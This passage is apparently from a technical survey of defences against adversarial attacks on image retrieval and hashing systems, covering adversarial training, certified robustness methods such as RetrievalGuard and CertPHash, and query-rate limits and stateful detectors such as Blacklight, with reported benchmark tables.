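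Li and colleagues report that QAIR had a much higher success rate than the decision-based attacks at the same perturbation budgets. They show this only in graphs and don't name the transformation. The comparison ranks the attacks but is little evidence of how well the defences work, since the decision-based attacks had also done badly on the undefended bird model.

Fixed transformations are a weak defence against query-based attacks. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail but always gives the same result for the same image, so the attacker can treat the compression and the network as one system. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022) reports high success rates on classifiers defended by JPEG compression, smoothing or a reduced number of colour levels. With only three bits per colour, the attack succeeded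 on at least 99.5% of images.

Random transformations affect the attacker's comparisons much as noise does. One method randomly resizes and pads the image before running the network. Byun and colleagues point out that this method works with any trained network but takes more computing time, because the padded image is larger.

Noise and random transformations are less effective against an adversarial image that succeeds by a wide margin. In Xiao and Wang's hashing experiments, most images made with momentum and random transformations still worked on the attacker's own model under strong noise. *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification* (2025) reports a similar result for systems that find photographs of the same person across cameras. Against JPEG compression or randomisation, the attack still lowered retrieval performance, with mean drop rates of 18% to 41%. An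 attacker who prepares such an image on a substitute model doesn't need to estimate gradients from queries, which noise would disrupt, and may need only a few queries to check the image.

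## Adversarial training of embeddings and hash codes

Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to small pixel changes, whereas adding noise only makes an attacker's measurements less reliable. The operator perturbs the training images to do as much damage as possible, then adjusts the weights so that the perturbed images' embeddings or hash codes move less. Afterwards, the operator has to run the whole gallery through the new network, and searches with ordinary images usually become less accurate.

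### A margin that survives a shift

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, with a query q at (0, 0), a matching image p at (0.5, 0) and a non-matching image n at (−0.9, 0). An attacker who perturbs the query moves its embedding by a distance r, while the stored embeddings of p and n stay fixed. The most damaging direction is straight towards n. The distance to p then grows to 0.5 + r and the distance to n shrinks to 0.9 − r, so p remains closer than n as long as r is below 0.2.

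Other arrangements are safer. The query has to move 0.27 to reach the perpendicular bisector between the two images if n is at (0, 0.9), and 0.7 if n is at (0.9, 0). A move of up to half the gap between the two distances, here 0.2, is safe for any arrangement and any number of dimensions.

If the perturbation budget lets an attacker move the query by 0.6 on an ordinary network but only 0.15 on an adversarially trained one, p stays first only on the second network. However, the shift has to shrink relative to the gaps between images. Dividing every embedding by four would also reduce the shift from 0.6 to 0.15, but it would reduce the safe distance from 0.2 to 0.05, so the attack would work just as well.

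### The min-max objective and why networks collapse

For a triplet loss, adversarial training solves

min over θ of E[ max over δ of max(0, β + d(q′, p′) − d(q′, n′)) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, E for the average over training triplets, and q′, p′ and n′ for the embeddings of the three images after each has received its own perturbation of at most ε. The inner maximisation is a white-box attack, usually several steps of projected gradient descent with the weights fixed. The outer minimisation is an ordinary training step on the perturbed images.

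*Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (Ke, 2025) perturbs all three images in this way. In the example above, moving the query reduces the gap by 2r, and moving p and n reduces it by another r each, so the correct order holds only if r is below 0.1. An attacker who controls only the query is weaker than one who can move all three images.

Adversarial training is easier for classifiers than for retrieval networks because a classifier's loss for an image depends only on that image and a fixed label. Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* that a retrieval network's loss for an image also depends on other images. Those images' embeddings change during training, and the attack may move them too. An exact solution would require perturbing the entire training set at once, so Panum and colleagues instead perturb one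 image in each pair or triplet.

Strong attacks during training can also push the network towards a useless solution of the triplet loss, known as model collapse, in which every image gets the same embedding. Both distances are then zero and the loss is exactly β, whatever the attacker does. With β at 0.2, the example triplet has a clean loss of zero. But if the training attack can move each of the three embeddings by 0.15, p ends up 0.2 further from the query than n, and the loss is 0.4. Collapse would reduce that loss to 0.2.

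Adversarial training can collapse in practice. In *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained three networks on the CUB-200 bird photographs with strong attacks and no safeguard. The networks' Recall@1 on clean images was between 0.8% and 7.8%.

A network that has collapsed to the same embedding for every image can still look robust, partly because an attack can't shift that embedding. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning* (Zhou and Patel, 2022) combines the results of ten attacks into one score, where higher is better. One collapsed network in the paper had a clean Recall@1 of 0.8% and scored 29.7, while a working network with a Recall@1 of 38.4% scored 29.6. Recall@1 with and without an attack is therefore a safer measure than the combined score.

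### Training with one perturbed image

Panum and colleagues avoid collapse by using a mild attack. It takes a single step, which needs little compute, and perturbs only the positive image, because moving images too close to the negatives can destabilise training. They train ResNet-50 networks with either the triplet loss or a contrastive loss, which works on pairs of images. The table gives Recall@1 for the contrastive loss, first on clean images and then under attack with ε = 0.01. Cars-196 contains 16,185 photographs of 196 car models.

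| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 59.1%, 3.9% | 58.2%, 20.3% |
| Cars-196 | 74.0%, 1.4% | 72.1%, 35.7% |
| Stanford Online Products (SOP) | 71.8%, 0.7% | 66.7%, 53.6% |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images by only one to five points, and on Stanford Online Products (SOP) the network keeps most of its accuracy under attack. With the triplet loss, Recall@1 under attack was lower on CUB-200 (16.9%) and SOP (39.3%) but about the same on Cars-196 (36.2%).

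The test was also mild, since the attack took only five gradient steps and its ε of 0.01 is a fifth of what QAIR allows on its benchmarks. The results show that a network can learn to resist very small perturbations with little downside, but not whether it can resist perturbations as large as QAIR's.

### Stronger attacks without collapse

Later defences allow 8/255, or about 0.03, and mostly differ in how they strengthen the training attack without causing collapse. Zhou and a series of co-authors developed three of them:

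- The embedding-shifted triplet (EST), from *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020), trains on images whose embeddings have moved as far as possible from their original positions.
- The anti-collapse triplet (ACT), which Zhou and colleagues proposed alongside their 2021 ranking attacks, perturbs the positive and the negative so that their embeddings meet, then trains the network to separate them.
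- Hardness manipulation (HM), from Zhou and Patel, attacks the triplet loss directly but stops early. The hardness of a triplet is d(q, p) − d(q, n), and the attack stops when it reaches a chosen value.

In the version of HM that Zhou and Patel recommend, the chosen value starts near −0.2, when the loss is high, and rises towards zero as the loss falls. The attack therefore aims to bring the negative almost as close as the positive but no closer. When Zhou and Patel set the value to zero from the start, the network collapsed.

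Tian and colleagues argue that perturbing all three images at once weakens the attack. Their method, CA-TRIDE, perturbs only the anchors in one batch of training images and only the positives and negatives in the next. The attack also keeps collapseness, a measure that warns of collapse, at or below zero. Collapseness is a version of hardness that gives more weight to the images nearest the anchor, where signs of collapse appear first.

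The next table compares the four defences on a ResNet-18. "Attacked" is the lowest Recall@1 under three white-box attacks designed to displace correct results. The "First result kept" columns give the share of attempts in which another white-box attack failed to push the original first result out of the top four. That attack's goal is a simplified version of QAIR's.

| Defence | CUB-200: clean, attacked | CUB-200: first result kept | SOP: clean, attacked | SOP: first result kept |
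|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9%, 0% | 0% | 62.9%, 0% | 0% |
| EST | 37.1%, 0.4% | 0% | 52.7%, 2.2% | 1.3% |
| ACT | 27.5%, 9.4% | 1.0% | 47.5%, 21.2% | 15.3% |
| HM | 34.9%, 16.7% | 2.9% | 46.8%, 37.9% | 45.6% |
| CA-TRIDE | 34.9%, 20.6% | 5.1% | 48.3%, 39.8% | 53.1% |

The EST figures come from training with eight attack steps. With 32 steps, EST's clean Recall@1 on CUB-200 fell to 8.5%, and the network still had negligible resistance to attack.

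These defences reduce clean accuracy far more than that of Panum and colleagues. CA-TRIDE loses 19 points on birds and about 15 on products. The networks are also smaller, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but a larger loss is expected with a budget three times as large. Zhou and Patel acknowledge that HM's clean accuracy depends heavily on how it selects triplets. An undefended network trained with the same selection scores 55.7% on CUB-200, so HM's defence lowers accuracy by closer to 21 points than 19.

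The columns for the first result differ greatly between datasets. On products, CA-TRIDE kept the original first result in the top four in more than half of the attacks, but on birds the attack displaced it 95% of the time. A defended network may still rank a bird of the right species first, but usually in a different photograph. That would be a failure for the copyright check in the QAIR paper, where the platform has to find one particular design.

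### Several networks and a vote

Ke reports a much smaller loss of performance on clean images at the same test budget. The method, ensemble adversarial training, divides the training data into parts and trains each network in a group on all parts but one, so that the networks differ. Each network trains on adversarial images made to fool the whole group. To classify a query, every network predicts a label, and the method chooses the most common one.

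The table gives clean and attacked Recall@1 for MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network. The attacks used ten steps and a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | No defence | One adversarially trained network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 53.3%, 7.2% | 53.2%, 18.0% | 52.8%, 24.0% |
| Cars-196 | 51.4%, 5.5% | 40.0%, 14.2% | 54.7%, 22.8% |
| In-Shop | 61.0%, 16.3% | 57.3%, 38.1% | 58.7%, 43.2% |

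The ensemble's clean accuracy is at most about two points below the undefended network's, even though Ke trained it against perturbations of 16/255. The attack used to test it was probably too weak to establish a large improvement over the defences above. That attack left the undefended network with a Recall@1 of 5% to 16%, while 32-step attacks at the same budget reduced Zhou and Patel's undefended networks to zero. Differences in the networks and training losses may explain part of this gap.

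The vote is a further reason for caution. Ke chose it over averaging the embeddings partly because an attacker can't differentiate through a vote. This blocks white-box gradients but doesn't necessarily make successful perturbations rarer, a problem known as gradient masking. A query attacker doesn't need gradients and can submit images and observe the outcome of the vote.

In a control experiment, three separately trained networks combined by the same vote scored 17.9% under attack on CUB-200. Ke doesn't say whether those three had adversarial training. If they didn't, the vote alone raised the score from 7.2% to 17.9%, most likely by obstructing the attack. If they did, the vote added nothing to the 18.0% of a single network. Ke also reports that each network in the ensemble is, on its own, more robust than the other defences, so the vote can't explain the whole gain.

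### Fine-tuning pretrained networks

*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) starts from SuperVLAD and BoQ, two networks built on the DINOv2 vision transformer. Networks of this kind now give the best retrieval results, but none of the defences above starts from one. SuperVLAD and BoQ locate a photograph by finding the most similar images in a database of photographs with known locations. Before this fine-tuning, a white-box attack with a budget of 1/255 reduced their Recall@1 to at most 0.2% on all four test sets.

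The method, ARAFT, adds two terms to the networks' usual training loss. One requires a perturbed query to rank its hardest positive, the photograph of the same place with the most distant embedding, above the five nearest photographs of other places. The other is the anchor term,

‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖²,

where x′ is the perturbed image, f the network in training and f₀ a frozen copy of the original network. It pulls the perturbed image's embedding towards the place where the original network put the clean image. This also discourages collapse, since a network that mapped everything to one point would be far from most of those positions.

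Kira and colleagues compare ARAFT with plain adversarial training, which uses the same attack and positives but omits the anchor and uses a simpler ranking loss. The figures are Recall@1 under a 100-step white-box attack, averaged over the four test sets.

| Network | Training | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD | Original | 84.2% | 0% | 0% |
| SuperVLAD | Plain adversarial | 61.7% | 46.4% | 32.0% |
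| SuperVLAD | ARAFT | 71.9% | 46.1% | 22.8% |
| BoQ | Original | 87.9% | 0% | 0% |
| BoQ | Plain adversarial | 63.4% | 47.2% | 31.6% |
| BoQ | ARAFT | 74.3% | 49.8% | 26.0% |

At 2/255, the anchor preserves about ten points of clean accuracy without reducing robustness. At 4/255, plain adversarial training is six to nine points more robust, so an operator has to weigh clean accuracy against robustness. At 8/255, twice the budget used in training, ARAFT's Recall@1 falls to between 0% and 6.4%, depending on the network and test set.

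The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. On Pitts30k, a set of street photographs, SuperVLAD loses only 1.6 points of clean accuracy and keeps a Recall@1 of 76.4% at 2/255. On Nordland, which shows the same railway line in different seasons, it loses 17 points and keeps 24.7%. Kira and colleagues chose their final networks to lose no more than five points on a validation set, but this limit did not hold for images unlike the training data. They advise operators to measure the loss on their own images, which would also make sense for a shop whose customers send blurry phone pictures.

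The anchor comes from earlier work on making CLIP more robust, which also helps with ordinary image search. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) compares robust versions of CLIP with standard CLIP and with DreamSim, which measures how similar two pictures look to people. In a search for images of the same subject, attacks reduced the mAP of both standard networks to nearly zero. The robust versions scored much higher under attack and lost only a little mAP on clean images.

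### Centre codes for deep hashing

Hashing has its own version of adversarial training, in which a binary code takes the place of the missing label. In *CgAT*, Wang, Lin and Li (2022) compute a centre code for each training image. It should be close to the codes of images that share a label with it and far from the codes of all the others. For the usual case, where two images are either similar or not, their formula amounts to

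centre code = sign(mean code of similar images − mean code of other images),

worked out separately for each bit.

Suppose 60% of the similar images have +1 in the third position, for a mean of 0.2, and 90% of the other images do, for a mean of 0.8. The difference is −0.6, so the centre code has −1 in that position. Although most similar images have +1 there, −1 distinguishes them better because 40% of them have it, compared with 10% of the other images.

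At each training step, an attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 takes seven gradient steps to move the image's code away from its centre code. The network is then trained to move the perturbed image's code back towards the centre code, while the usual hashing loss still applies to clean images. The attack and the training both use the network's outputs before the sign function. Wang and colleagues keep updating the centre codes as the network's codes change.

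An earlier defence, ATRDH, trains on attacks that target a randomly chosen label. A random label may be easy or hard to reach, so many of these attacks are weaker than they could be. The table compares the two defences on the hashing network DPSH with 32-bit codes, using mAP on clean images and under the strongest attack in the paper, which takes 100 steps to move an image's code away from the centre code.

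| Dataset | No defence | ATRDH | CgAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K | 84.0%, 17.0% | 76.7%, 28.0% | 77.1%, 37.9% |
| NUS-WIDE | 82.2%, 9.9% | 70.4%, 30.8% | 72.1%, 54.4% |
| MS-COCO | 60.5%, 8.9% | 48.0%, 22.6% | 54.1%, 34.2% |

CgAT raises scores under attack by 21 to 44 points and lowers them on clean images by 6 to 10 points. The clearest success is on NUS-WIDE, where a random order would score only about 31%. On FLICKR-25K, about half of all images count as relevant to a typical query, so the attacked network, at 37.9%, still does worse than a random order.

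Wang and colleagues give a more flattering headline figure for CgAT on FLICKR-25K, an average lead of 18.61 points over ATRDH. It comes from a weaker attack, SDHA, which left CgAT with 53.4% at 32 bits. The 64-bit networks contribute most to the average lead. At that length, CgAT scored 69.9% under SDHA but only 50.9% under HAG, an older and simpler attack. The higher score evidently reflects SDHA's poor performance on that network more than the strength of the defence.

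Semantic-aware adversarial training (SAAT) is closely related. It computes a "mainstay code" that represents the image's meaning, as a centre code does. During training, the attack maximises the Hamming distance between the perturbed image's code and the mainstay code, and the network learns to minimise it. SAAT's attack was one of the baselines in the EmbSTar comparison.

### What white-box tests imply for query attackers

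Nearly all these results come from tests in which the attacker has the network's weights. Zhou and Patel argue that these tests also cover black-box attackers, who know less. That would be true if the tests used the best possible attack, because if no perturbation within the budget achieves the goal, no number of queries will find one. But each test runs only a particular attack, which can fail even when a successful perturbation exists.

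The strength of the argument therefore depends on the strength of the test. Five or ten gradient steps are weak evidence, and SDHA's failure on a network that HAG could attack shows that testing with a single method can be misleading. The evidence for ARAFT is stronger. When Kira and colleagues increased the number of attack steps from 100 to 500, or restarted the attack from random points, Recall@1 on their largest test set didn't change. At a budget of about 32/255 it fell to zero, as it should if the gradients still guide the attack. However, they didn't run any gradient-free or transfer attacks, which are the usual way to detect gradient masking that more gradient steps would miss. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) avoids the need for such tests by proving a radius within which no attack can succeed.

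The defence's evaluation and the attack must also have the same perturbation budget and goal. QAIR allows a perturbation of 0.05 (almost 13/255) on its benchmarks, while the ranking defences were tested at 8/255 and ARAFT mainly at 2/255 and 4/255. White-box results at a small budget do not bound the success of a query attack with a larger one.

The attack on the first result gives a rough estimate of how well CA-TRIDE would resist QAIR, which has to displace every original result. On SOP, CA-TRIDE kept the first result in the top four 53% of the time, and QAIR would fail on those images. If the white-box attack was close to the best possible, QAIR could succeed on at most 47% of images with a budget of 8/255. It succeeded on 90% of SOP images against an undefended network, but with a larger budget. On CUB-200 the same limit is 95%, so CA-TRIDE would provide very little protection there.

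Adversarial training probably also increases the number of queries an attack needs, which cannot be inferred from a limit on its success. If a perturbation moves the embedding a quarter as far as before, an attacker needs a trial step about four times as long to make two results swap places, and more of the shorter steps return an identical list. BACH would have a similar problem, since CgAT trains a network to keep its outputs near the centre code even when the image changes. Attacks limited to very few queries, such as the Order Attack on JD SnapShop, would be affected most.

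No published experiment appears to measure how many extra queries an attacker needs against models trained with EST, ACT, HM, CA-TRIDE, ARAFT or CgAT. The closest is the robust-training test in the QAIR supplement, which doesn't establish that number for the defence it tested.

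## RetrievalGuard: a guarantee for the nearest neighbour

RetrievalGuard computes a certified radius for each query image, and no change to the image within that radius can make the first result wrong. The proof by Wu and colleagues covers every possible attack within the radius, but the radius is far smaller than the changes made by the attacks described so far.

RetrievalGuard adapts randomised smoothing, a technique from research on classifiers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), a smoothed classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the image can't change the result. A retrieval network produces a vector instead of a label, so Wu and colleagues average the vectors of the noisy copies.

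### The smoothed embedding

If f is the original network, the smoothed embedding of an image x is

g(x) = E[f(x + z)],

the average embedding over all noisy copies of x. The noise z is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

This average can't change quickly, whatever the network. The noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it, and a slightly altered image has almost the same cloud. The overlapping part contributes equally to both averages, so only the rest can make them differ. If the attacker's change has an l2 norm, or length, of r, then

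‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ 2F · [2Φ(r/2σ) − 1].

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and the bracket is the share of one cloud that doesn't overlap with the other. F is the maximum length of an embedding, which is 1 here because the network scales every embedding to length 1. Two embeddings can therefore be at most 2 apart.

With σ = 1 and r = 0.25, the bracket is about 0.10, so the smoothed embedding moves by at most 0.20.

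### From a gap to a radius

Let d be the distance from the query to the nearest wrong gallery image minus the distance to the nearest correct one, with both measured between smoothed embeddings. As in the triplet example in the previous section, the first result stays correct if the query's embedding moves by less than d/2. Setting the bound above equal to d/2 and solving for r gives the certified radius:

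r = 2σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + d/8F).

Suppose the nearest correct image is at distance 0.5 and the nearest wrong one at 0.9, so d is 0.4. Then Φ⁻¹(0.55) is 0.126, and the radius is 0.25σ. The table lists this radius for the four noise levels that Wu and colleagues tested. The last column shows the largest radius the formula allows, which occurs when the query exactly matches a correct image and every wrong image is at distance 2.

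| Noise σ | Radius for a gap of 0.4 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.126 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.251 | 1.35 |

More noise gives a larger radius only if the gap stays the same. In practice the gap shrinks, because the network has to recognise products through the noise. At σ = 1, the noise is as large as the whole range from black to white.

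### What the average costs

No one can compute the average exactly, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This takes about three minutes per image on one graphics card, whereas an ordinary search needs only one pass through the network.

To allow for sampling error, they subtract a safety margin from the measured gap. For n copies, a k-dimensional embedding and a permitted failure probability α, the margin is

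4 · √(8F² ln(4(k + 1)/α) / 3n).

With the paper's settings (100,000 copies, k = 128 and α = 0.01), the margin is 0.068, which lowers the radius in the example from 0.25 to 0.21 at σ = 1. Using 10,000 copies cuts the computation time to a tenth but raises the margin to 0.215. If the gap is smaller than the margin, the method gives no certificate, even when the first result is correct. This happened for about 4% of images with 100,000 copies and 14% with 10,000.

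Wu and colleagues also smooth the gallery. At three minutes per image, smoothing 60,000 images would take one card 125 days. The proof doesn't require this smoothing, only that the gallery vectors stay fixed while the query changes. An operator could keep the existing gallery embeddings and smooth only the queries, which would also halve the safety margin. But ordinary embeddings might match the averaged ones less well, which would reduce the gaps.

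### Certified recall

Wu and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on the SOP product photographs, CUB-200 and Cars-196. They measured certified Recall@1, the share of queries whose first result is correct and whose certified radius exceeds a given value.

Wu and colleagues report certified recall only as curves, which for SOP cover radii from 0 to 0.20. The recall scale on their slides ends at 0.6 for a network with ordinary training and at 0.7 for one trained on noisy images, so certified recall at radius zero was probably close to those values at best. Weak noise preserves more recall at small radii but can't certify large ones, while strong noise can certify larger radii but lowers recall at small ones. Training on noisy images helped at every noise level.

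Wu and colleagues give no results for the network before smoothing, so the loss of clean accuracy is unknown. The undefended network in the QAIR tests had a Recall@1 of 0.724 on SOP, with a gallery about ten times as large as theirs. A larger gallery makes the task harder, so smoothing probably lowers accuracy noticeably, but the networks differ too much for a direct comparison.

### A radius of 0.2 beside a change of 19.4

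QAIR's benchmark budget allows each image value to change by up to 0.05. If every value in a 224 by 224 colour image changes by that much, the perturbation has an l2 norm of 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19.4, which is nearly 100 times the largest radius on the SOP curves.

A change of length 0.2, spread evenly over the image, would alter each value by about an eighth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, which an ordinary image file can't store. An attacker who uploads such files could change at most 2,601 values, fewer than 2% of the total, by one step each and stay within the radius. The Order Attack's budget on JD SnapShop allowed every value to change by one step. That change has a length of 1.52, which exceeds even the theoretical maximum of 1.35 for σ = 1.

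The main reason is the choice of norm. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so it gives a guarantee in l2 distance, while the attacks limit the change to each pixel separately. A tiny change to every pixel adds up to a large l2 distance. Certifying an l2 distance of 19.4 would require σ to be at least 14 even with the largest possible gap, and no network could recognise a product through that much noise.

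### Why the number of queries doesn't matter

No successful adversarial image exists within the certified radius, so neither extra queries nor access to the model's weights can help the attacker. Noise without a certificate only makes successful images harder to find, and an attacker can average out the noise.

RetrievalGuard does this averaging itself, so it doesn't hide the gradient. Outside the radius, it may make an attack easier to guide, because a smoothed embedding changes gradually and gives cleaner feedback. Wu and colleagues ran no attacks, so their results don't show how many queries QAIR would need against a smoothed network.

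The guarantee also applies to the exact average, while a working system estimates it from a limited number of noisy copies. Near the edge of the radius, the correct and wrong images may be almost equally close, so a sampling error could put the wrong one first. An attacker who resubmits the same image many times might occasionally get that result, and would get it more often if the system used fewer copies per search.

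### From the first result to the top K

RetrievalGuard certifies the class of the first result, not the particular image, so for a copyright check the operator would have to treat the original design as the only correct image. Wu and colleagues leave guarantees for longer lists of results to future work.

RetrievalGuard's argument extends easily to QAIR's goal, however. Suppose the first result is at distance 0.50 from the query, the second at 0.60 and the seventeenth at 0.90. If the query's embedding moves by less than 0.20, half the gap between the first and seventeenth, only the 15 images ranked between them can overtake the first, so it stays in the top 16 and QAIR fails. At σ = 1, this gives a radius of 0.25, compared with 0.06 for keeping the same image in first place.

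*Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) had already extended smoothing to the top k labels of a classifier. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) certifies searches that find captions for an image. It keeps public encoders unchanged and adds a small network that removes noise from the image and another that corrects the embedding. Its bound also accounts for how stable each image's embedding is under noise, while RetrievalGuard's bound assumes the worst possible network.

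The table shows their results for the encoder SigLIP 2 on MS-COCO photographs. Each of the last four columns gives the percentage of images with a correct caption in the required position and a certificate at that column's radius.

| Noise σ | Correct caption in | Before smoothing | Radius 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | First place | 67.7 | 65.4 | 32.4 | 29.2 | 0.0 |
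| 0.25 | First place | 67.7 | 60.1 | 27.3 | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| 0.5 | First place | 67.7 | 43.9 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.25 | Top five | 77.9 | 71.3 | 29.8 | 23.1 | 16.4 |

Here, accuracy before any attack falls by about eight points at σ = 0.25 and by 24 at σ = 0.5. Most of the remaining correct results have no certificate, even at a radius of 0.125.

Retrieval is much harder to certify than classification. With the same encoder and σ = 0.5, Xia and colleagues certified 81.3% of ImageNet images but 7.1% of the caption searches at a radius of 0.5. The ImageNet test had only 50 classes, while many COCO captions describe similar scenes and lie close together, as the images in a large shop's gallery would.

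Keeping the whole top-K list unchanged is harder still, because two nearly tied images at the cut-off can swap places after a tiny change. Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, define a radius for this goal and note that it can be close to zero for an ordinary embedding. They propose fine-tuning the network for each query and prove that this gives a larger radius, assuming a margin and a limit on how fast the network's output changes. The proof also treats the fine-tuned network as fixed, but an attacker who changes the query also changes the image used for fine-tuning.

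*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves a similar result for the whole set of relevant items. Suppose every relevant item scores at least m above a threshold and every other item scores at least m below it. If the encoder's output moves at most L times as far as its input, changing the input by less than m/L does not change the set.

A known value of L would also remove the need for sampling. For classifiers, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that it allows certification with one pass through the network. Most standard networks without attention layers have a finite L, but it has to be known and small enough to give a useful radius. Wu and colleagues chose smoothing partly because networks built to keep L small are hard to train.

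*Risk Controlled Image Retrieval* offers another kind of guarantee, that with a chosen probability the returned set contains the true nearest neighbours. This addresses reliability rather than deliberate attacks.

### Certificates for hash matching

Work on hashing certifies whether an altered image still matches a stored reference, meaning their hashes differ by no more than a threshold. A match keeps the reference in the results of a system that retrieves by threshold, but not necessarily in a top-K list.

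*CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If an input lies between −1 and 2 and a layer doubles it, the output must lie between −2 and 4. Each layer's range is calculated this way, up to the final hash, and training keeps the final range narrow. On COCO photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, all 10,000 test images had a certificate for changes of up to 8/255 to every pixel value, compared with only 0.01% under ordinary adversarial training. Certified training took about five times as long as ordinary training, but searches take no longer.

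This guarantee covers perturbations of the size that attackers use, though on very small images, and it requires a new network. A certificate against evasion is also worthless if the hash matches everything. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that one version of CertPHash matched every pair of unrelated images in its tests. The tests used the same threshold for all eight hashes, which may not have suited this version.

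Their own defence, DualShield, works with existing hashes, including some designed for image retrieval. It adds noise with σ = 0.1 to the reference and the query 5,000 times and measures how often they still match. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is a statistical lower bound on the match rate. Seven of the eight hashes had a mean radius of 0.2993, the highest possible with these settings. Even if all 5,000 pairs match, p is only 0.9986, so the radius reflects the noise level and sample size more than the hash.

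Sun and colleagues also tested DualShield against a query attack. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues ran such a test. The attack used NES with up to 1,500 queries and read the Hamming score after each one. Perturbations were limited to l2 lengths of 40, 90 or 180 on images of 512 by 512 pixels, far beyond the certified radius. The smallest budget is about 0.045 per pixel value, close to QAIR's. Averaged over the three budgets, the attack succeeded 20.6% of the time on the original hashes and 18.0% with smoothing alone, so smoothing gave little protection outside the certified region.

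Adding the second part of DualShield lowered the success rate to 1.3%. This part changes each pixel value by up to 16/255 before the image is published, to make the image's match harder to break. The operator therefore has to process the image before attackers obtain a copy, which is impossible for a picture already in circulation.

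## Query limits and detection of attack sequences

An operator can also defend against these attacks by monitoring queries, without changing the model. It can count the images each account sends and cap the number, compare each new image with earlier ones to find the runs of near-identical images that most query attacks produce, or check each image for signs of tampering before returning results.

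### What a daily limit stops

JD SnapShop's limit of 500 queries per user per day applied to its free plan. The table shows how long one free account would need to run some of the attacks in the earlier sections.

| Attack | Queries | Time at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| QAIR on one image with a ready-made substitute, as on Bing | 33 | Under 7% of one day's allowance |
| Order Attack on one image, as in the main experiments | 1,000 | 2 days |
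| QAIR's crawl to train a substitute | 1,111 | 2.2 days |
| Decision-based attack on one image, at the limit in the QAIR tests | 10,000 | 20 days |

A limit of 500 searches a day per account does not stop a 33-query attack, since one account could still perturb 15 images a day. Making a single attack take a week would require a limit of five searches a day, which shoppers would not accept. The limit works better against attacks on many images. The Bing test used 33 queries on each of 1,000 images, which would have taken one account 66 days.

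Even a long delay may not stop a determined attacker. Zhou and colleagues ran 557 attacks of up to 100 queries each for their JD results, which would take up to 111 days of one free account's allowance. An attacker could also get around a per-account limit by using several accounts.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed examining the sequence of queries instead of single images. A query attack keeps sending slightly different versions of the same picture, which ordinary users seldom do. The detector is called stateful because it stores earlier queries. It turns each image into a vector and measures the average distance to the most similar earlier images from the same account. If that distance is too small, it flags the account.

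*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) reports that this detector needed 52 to 54 queries to flag an attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers. A 33-query attack would be over by then. The detector is also too slow to compare queries across all accounts. Checking each new query against a million stored images took 12 seconds, while the classifier took 0.05 seconds.

Their own system, Blacklight, replaces the vectors with compact fingerprints and ignores accounts altogether. It computes a fingerprint in four steps:

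1. It adds a secret random number s to each pixel value x and rounds the result down to a coarse level, ⌊((x + s) mod 255) / 50⌋. If x is 100 and s is 30, the level is 2, and it stays at 2 if x rises to 104. Many small changes disappear in this way.
2. It lays the rows of pixels end to end and takes every run of 20 consecutive values, or 50 for larger images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 overlapping runs.
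3. It applies a cryptographic hash function to each run. Unlike a deep hashing network, this function gives unrelated outputs for inputs that differ at all.
4. It keeps the 50 largest hash values as the fingerprint.

The hash values are effectively random numbers, so keeping the largest ones selects a random sample of the runs, but two copies of an image always yield the same sample. If one value in the image changes level, only the 20 runs that contain it change, so the fingerprint loses on average about 0.3 of its 50 entries. The fingerprints of unrelated photographs share almost no entries.

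Blacklight flags a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 of its 50 entries with any one stored fingerprint. It looks fingerprints up by their entries, so the search takes about the same time however many it has stored. A million fingerprints fit in 2 gigabytes, and the operator clears the store every day or two.

The service then rejects the flagged query. Li, Shan and colleagues preferred this to banning accounts because a false alarm blocks only one search by an ordinary user, and because an attacker gains nothing by opening a new account.

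### How early Blacklight detects an attack

Li, Shan and colleagues ran eight query attacks against classifiers for digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each attack tried to force a particular wrong label within 100,000 queries. Blacklight detected every run, usually after two to eight queries. The table gives ImageNet results for four of the attacks.

| Attack | Queries answered before detection | Share of all queries flagged | Average queries without Blacklight |
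|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 2 | 99.4% | 11,201 |
| HopSkipJump | 7 | 98.7% | 12,402 |
| SurFree | 7 | 97.6% | 8,783 |
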